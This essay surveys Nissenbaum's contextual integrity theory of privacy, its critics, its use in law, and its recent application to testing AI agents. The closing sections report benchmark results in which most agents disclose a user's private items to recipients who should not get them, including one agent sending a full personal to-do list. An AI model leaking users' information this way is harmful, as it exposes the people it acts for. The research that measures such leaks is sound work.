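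Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, argues that a technology can reinforce existing injustice without breaking any norm, and so stay "under the radar". For example, landlords who have always checked tenants' criminal records might buy software that does the same checks faster and shuts the same people out more thoroughly. He is directly criticizing Elizabeth O'Neill's broader theory in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), which extends Nissenbaum's idea from privacy to all the effects of technology, but his point about injustice applies to both.

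In her 2023 reply, O'Neill grants that some harmful technologies break no norm, but answers that her procedure still has the evaluator examine how the technology affects people's ends. At the last step, the evaluator may also appeal to ethical principles from outside the theory. An evaluator could thus oppose a coal plant because nature has value in itself, even in a society that places no value on it. This answer works for O'Neill's procedure, but only by relying on other moral principles. It is harder to apply to the book because, on Prégent's reading, Nissenbaum's heuristic reaches the moral steps only after the evaluator has flagged a departure from existing norms.

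O'Neill's second answer is more useful to Nissenbaum. O'Neill varies the strength of the presumption, making it stronger for old norms and weaker where circumstances have changed or where we understand well what a norm does. Recent surveillance would then get little protection merely for being established. But O'Neill also advises caution about young practices that have become deeply intertwined with others, and suggests the internet as a possible example. A company that depends on tracking its users could use the same argument to defend the tracking.

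### When technology changes the values too

Prégent's main objection concerns "socially disruptive technologies", which change a context's values along with its norms. Her examples include civil aviation, the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web. During such a change, the old values have lost their authority and the new ones are still forming, so she concludes that an evaluator can judge the technology only in retrospect. Nissenbaum's 2019 proposal to skip the comparison with older norms doesn't resolve this objection, because the evaluator would still need to know the context's purposes.

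How much this matters depends on how often a technology changes what a context is for. The web transformed how people look things up, but they still want to find out what is true without somebody watching them. Prégent admits she has no clear threshold for when a technology is disruptive enough, so it is hard to know in advance when to set the heuristic aside. Evaluators can still use the general values in step 7, such as autonomy and fairness, although she thinks they must first adapt these values to each context.

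Van de Poel describes a harder case, in which social media mix friendship, work and public debate, so users may not know which context's norms apply to a post. Step 2 of Nissenbaum's heuristic requires the evaluator to identify the prevailing context. But an evaluator could examine the effects on each context separately and still not know whether it is good for a technology to merge them, because the purposes of any one context don't determine whether it should remain separate from the others.

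## How the book was received and how law and computing use it

The book's first reviewers liked it. In 2011 Wong, then a law student in Toronto, called it "fair, balanced, densely-written and rigorous" in the *German Law Journal*, and was thankful that it never mentioned Big Brother. The evidence for three other reviews is weaker because it comes mainly from excerpts that Nissenbaum's publisher picked to advertise the book. Tony Doyle expected it to be "required reading for a long while to come" for anyone contributing to the ethics of privacy, and Evgeny Morozov, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, called it "badly needed and accessible". Michael Birnhack, in *Jurimetrics*, thought it signalled the beginning of a new privacy paradigm, though he said this would be easier to judge in hindsight.

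Birnhack also objected that although the heuristic looks neutral, many of its stages "require its users to make normative judgments", and these depend on who is judging. Diamantis quotes this objection, which the publisher left out. Nissenbaum could agree about the last three steps, since she included them for moral judgement. The objection is more serious for step 5, as the dispute over search engines and libraries showed.

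Wong also had reservations, and thought Nissenbaum should have done more to accept that ideas of privacy were changing, because social networks had made the old division between public and private much less relevant and younger people had dismissed many of the fears. This argument is weak, since a change in what people do does not show that the change is good. Wong's narrower complaints are stronger. The book draws mostly on American material, and when Nissenbaum discusses a Canadian dispute over the disclosure of medical prescriptions, she admits to knowing "too little about the details" but draws a conclusion anyway. This matters because her theory depends so much on local norms. Wong also wanted more on social media, where norms were still forming.

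### How standard a reference it has become

To see how legal scholars use the theory, Diamantis searched the legal database Westlaw for secondary sources, such as law review articles, published since 2019 that mentioned "contextual integrity". Of the 151 he found, only ten discussed the theory critically and chose a different one. Among those that did more than mention it, 85 per cent adopted it without discussing it critically. He concludes that it is now a dominant theory of privacy, and perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

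Diamantis's count supports a smaller claim, that people who bring up the theory rarely go on to question it. He searched for the theory's name, so an article that treats privacy as control and never mentions Nissenbaum would not be among the 151. His figures are also not specific to the book. For example, he reports a fifth-place ranking for yearly accesses among articles with "privacy" in the title on HeinOnline, another legal database, but the ranking is for her 2004 article. It seems safest to call the book the standard reference for one of the leading theories. Diamantis cites two legal scholars, Ignacio Cofone and Adriana Robertson, who in 2018 listed access, control and context as the three dominant conceptions of privacy.

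Computer scientists have adopted the theory widely but only in part. In *Contextual Integrity Through the Lens of Computer Science* (2017), Sebastian Benthall, Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum surveyed papers in the field that used it. According to Diamantis, they found that researchers understood the theory to varying degrees and none disputed it, but no paper's technical work built on its normative part. The engineers used the contexts and parameters but left out steps 7 to 9.

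### "Respect for Context"

The book favours privacy law written sector by sector, as in the United States, where separate statutes cover health records, credit reports and financial institutions. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, still saw merit in this approach because lawmakers can fit the rules to each setting, but she wanted "sector" to mean more than "industry" and to include politics, religion and family life. She would also rely first on people who know a field, such as health care or education, rather than on privacy experts, to work out its norms. An obvious weakness of the approach is that data easily leaves its sector. American health-privacy law binds "covered entities" such as hospitals, but a company that sells fitness trackers may collect a good deal of data about a customer's heart without being a covered entity.

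That paper is mainly about the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama White House published in February 2012. The third of its seven principles, "Respect for Context", gave consumers a right to expect companies to handle personal data in ways "consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data". The other six were versions of long-established fair information practices. The Federal Trade Commission, until then the lead agency on commercial privacy, issued its own recommendations to businesses and policymakers the following month. Nissenbaum credits both documents with trying to get beyond the status quo, but her argument concerns only the Bill of Rights.

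Privacy advocates welcomed the White House principles, and so did Google and Intel. Nissenbaum suspected that the two sides, long opposed, had agreed to different things, because "context" is "mercilessly ambiguous". The traditional principles confine a company to the purposes it has specified, but let it specify almost any purpose. How much data it may collect and how well it must secure that data then depend on those purposes. A substantive meaning for "context" could restrict the purposes themselves.

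She found three competing readings of "context" in the comments that companies and others had submitted. If context means a company's business model, the principle allows whatever the company decides its business needs. If it means the technology, whatever a platform makes possible becomes legitimate. For instance, after people gained the means to delete third-party cookies, companies restored tracking with flash cookies and browser fingerprinting, and on this reading nobody would have grounds to object. Reading context as an industry is somewhat better, because an industry might settle on a decent common standard. But its dominant firms would have the most say in that standard, so in the "information sector" the companies that most need restraining would have the most influence over the rules.

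Nissenbaum reads "context" as a social domain. Fitbit and Uber both make mobile apps, but people use them for different purposes and can expect different treatment of their data. She thinks this reading could have saved Google from the failure of Buzz, a social network built on its users' email connections. The plan made sense technically and commercially, but people use email in many separate parts of their lives. She proposed adding one word to the principle, so that it would refer to the "social context".

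Her objections to the rival readings are convincing, but the amendment would settle less than she hoped, because a company could accept that contexts are social and still argue that the relevant one is commerce. Diamantis notes that American privacy statutes, most of them passed by the states, still rely largely on notice and choice.

### What companies could do with the theory in court

Diamantis asks what would happen if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule. He imagines a neutral judge hearing a case between a company that collects data and a person who objects. The judge first has to decide what the context is. Nissenbaum treats someone typing into Google as a researcher. Google would probably describe the same person as a consumer of its services, or as a product for its advertisers, and the advertisers and the websites in the search results might have their own descriptions.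 The judge then has to weigh values such as autonomy, efficiency, democracy and security, with no ranking among them. Almost every flow of information promotes some of these values and hinders others, so Diamantis doubts that the theory yields any clear-cut violations. Under a theory based on consent, by contrast, a company that never disclosed what it was doing has clearly broken the rule.

When a standard is this open, the side with better lawyers tends to win. Companies also come to court repeatedly with much the same position, while the people suing them are unorganised and want different things. And companies write the privacy policies, which may be the only record a judge has of what either side expected.

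His most original point is that privacy shrinks over time even if judges err equally often in both directions. If a judge wrongly forbids a harmless practice, the company can alter it slightly and try again, and someone else will have to bring a new case. But when a judge wrongly allows a harmful practice, the victims cannot change the facts to force another hearing, and as people get used to the practice, it becomes the norm that later judges use for comparison.

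Courts handle other vague standards by building up precedents, but Diamantis argues that under contextual integrity a ruling about one context gives little guidance about the next. He is right about different contexts, but he seems too pessimistic about cases within the same context. A ruling that search histories are confidential, for example, would help the next person who sued a search company. A better defence of the framework is that legislators could work through the heuristic and write the result into a statute, as with the rule on psychotherapy notes, so that judges would only have to apply the statute. This fits Nissenbaum's preference for sectoral law. However, it also moves the dispute to the legislature, and Diamantis chose to study judges partly because he thinks industry is less likely to capture them.

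Diamantis defends no rival theory, and he concedes that contextual integrity may still be the best one available and might erode privacy more slowly than the others. He also admits that the lawsuits he describes are somewhat far-fetched, because most privacy statutes do not let individuals sue. He suggests three repairs: describe contexts from the data subject's point of view, rank the values, and ban a few practices outright, such as facial recognition in public spaces. Each would make the theory more predictable, though he wonders whether the result would still be contextual integrity.

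### A test of AI agents

Computer scientists now use the theory to test AI agents, which read a person's messages, calendar and notes and then act on their behalf. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) presents one such test, AgentCIBench. Each of its 117 scenarios consists of the contents of a user's apps, an ordinary request, a recipient, and lists of the items the agent must and must not share. None involves an attacker. The scenarios target three kinds of mistake: including private items that sit next to the relevant ones, sending everything when the request is vague, and sending something to the wrong person.

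Twelve of the 15 agents disclosed at least one forbidden item in more than half of the scenarios, and the average disclosure rate was 67.9 per cent. An agent's task completion rate was a poor predictor of how often it leaked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6 per cent of the tasks and leaked in 98.3 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2 per cent and leaked in 13.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8 per cent, a low rate largely because it refused 41.9 per cent of the requests. When it attempted a task, it leaked about a third of the time.

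These rates are not estimates of how often agents leak information in daily use, because Goel and Gurevych started from 28 everyday requests, had a program generate variations, and kept only those in which other AI models both did the task and leaked. They therefore treat the results as a ranking of agents. The ranking is already dated, since *Capable but Careless* appeared in June and *AgentCIScope* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, cites Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5.

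In the main test, the agents read the contents of the apps as text and wrote a single reply. When Goel and Gurevych let the two Claude models operate the apps themselves, Opus leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced output, and Sonnet 4.6 did in 8 of 10. In one run, the user asked for a quick message telling Nora, who had requested a status update, what remained on the to-do list. Opus sent her all 12 items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. This arguably followed the instruction, so counting it as a violation requires a norm about what a person in Nora's position should learn. Here, that norm came from the list of forbidden items.

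When the agent was told to name the recipient and the norms appropriate to that recipient before writing, leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent across three models, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63.2 to 86.3 per cent. A separate model that censored the drafts also reduced leaks, but it removed so much that completion fell to 22.5 per cent. So at least one part of Nissenbaum's framework, its attention to who receives the information, seems useful as a practical instruction.

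### Agents that work across many contexts

Goel and Gurevych could say in advance what was appropriate because they controlled every scenario. In March 2026, thirty specialists in the security and privacy of AI agents met in Valencia and disagreed about whether the theory works outside such conditions. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that some would discard it because agents act in a space that does not yet have well-defined norms. Others think the underlying idea is sound and only its application has to change. Jenkins and colleagues call for new theoretical work either way, since agents also help shape the norms under which they act.

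In one of their examples, an agent trying to book a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first provider still has the address. This is a real problem, but the five parameters describe it easily: a business received an address for a booking that was never made. Many of an agent's tasks end like this, with a familiar recipient whose norms still apply. Those who would discard the theory have a stronger case when agents pass information to one another. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a user may withdraw consent halfway through a task while a second agent carries on. That agent's social role is hard to identify, and without a role the evaluator cannot properly specify the recipient.

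Memory is another disputed case. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defends the theory as a good fit for assistants that remember earlier conversations. Such an assistant may properly receive a fact in one conversation and then use it in another where different norms apply. A rule about who may have access would not cover this, because the assistant's access was legitimate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes the risk from assistants used for both work and private life.

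Both arguments assume that somebody can tell when one context ends and another begins. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a 2025 symposium of the theory's own research community, where speakers on theory doubted this because platforms and AI systems increasingly set the boundaries themselves, often without users knowing. One speaker, Armen Khatchatourov, suggested a move towards "contextual flexibility". Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin instead proposed a minimum standard of human dignity that would hold in every context. Their standard resembles the outright bans that Diamantis recommends, and an evaluator could apply it even when the context is unclear.

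### The complaint about fixed rules

Some of the theory's supporters complain that engineers use its vocabulary but ignore the rest. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, examined nine studies that applied contextual integrity to language models and found that eight did not keep to its definition of privacy. Those eight measured leaks of sensitive data, how little a model shared, or whether it complied with a law. But complying with the law does not guarantee complying with privacy norms. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. The criticism applies only partly to AgentCIBench, where the same item can be right for one recipient and wrong for another. But its scores are still rates of "leakage" against a fixed list, and the procedure does not check whether that list is justified.

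Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, make a similar complaint about tools that protect what people type into chatbots. They argue that attempts to build the theory into such tools tend to encode fixed norms taken from legal codes, surveys or the researchers' own judgement. Over three-quarters of the 31 papers they read proposed a method meant for every use of a chatbot, and all 11 tools they examined were also meant for every use. They would rather see developers separate the uses, as with ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare. That would bring contexts back through product design, but a company that draws the boundaries to suit its products comes close to defining context by business model, which Nissenbaum rejected.

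Some evidence also supports fixed rules, provided that people write them. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) presents a document system for organisations such as clinics in which a simple program, not the language model, decides who may read what. The program checks the requester's role and relationship to the patient against labels and assignments that a responsible authority has set, and refuses anything they do not permit. With labels written by people, it applied the policy correctly to all 2,520 test requests. When language models wrote the labels, they judged a document's sensitivity correctly 78 to 86 per cent of the time, but the weakest result for the list of permitted readers was 23 per cent. The difference makes sense, because the model has the document's contents, but who ought to read it depends on norms that the document does not state.

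This reliability comes with a limitation, because the program does not check the transmission principle separately and uses roles and relationships in its place. A doctor covering for a colleague in an emergency could not open the patient's file until somebody updated the list of assignments. Thornton and colleagues treat whether a policy is good as a separate question, so whoever writes the labels still has to work through the moral steps of the heuristic first.
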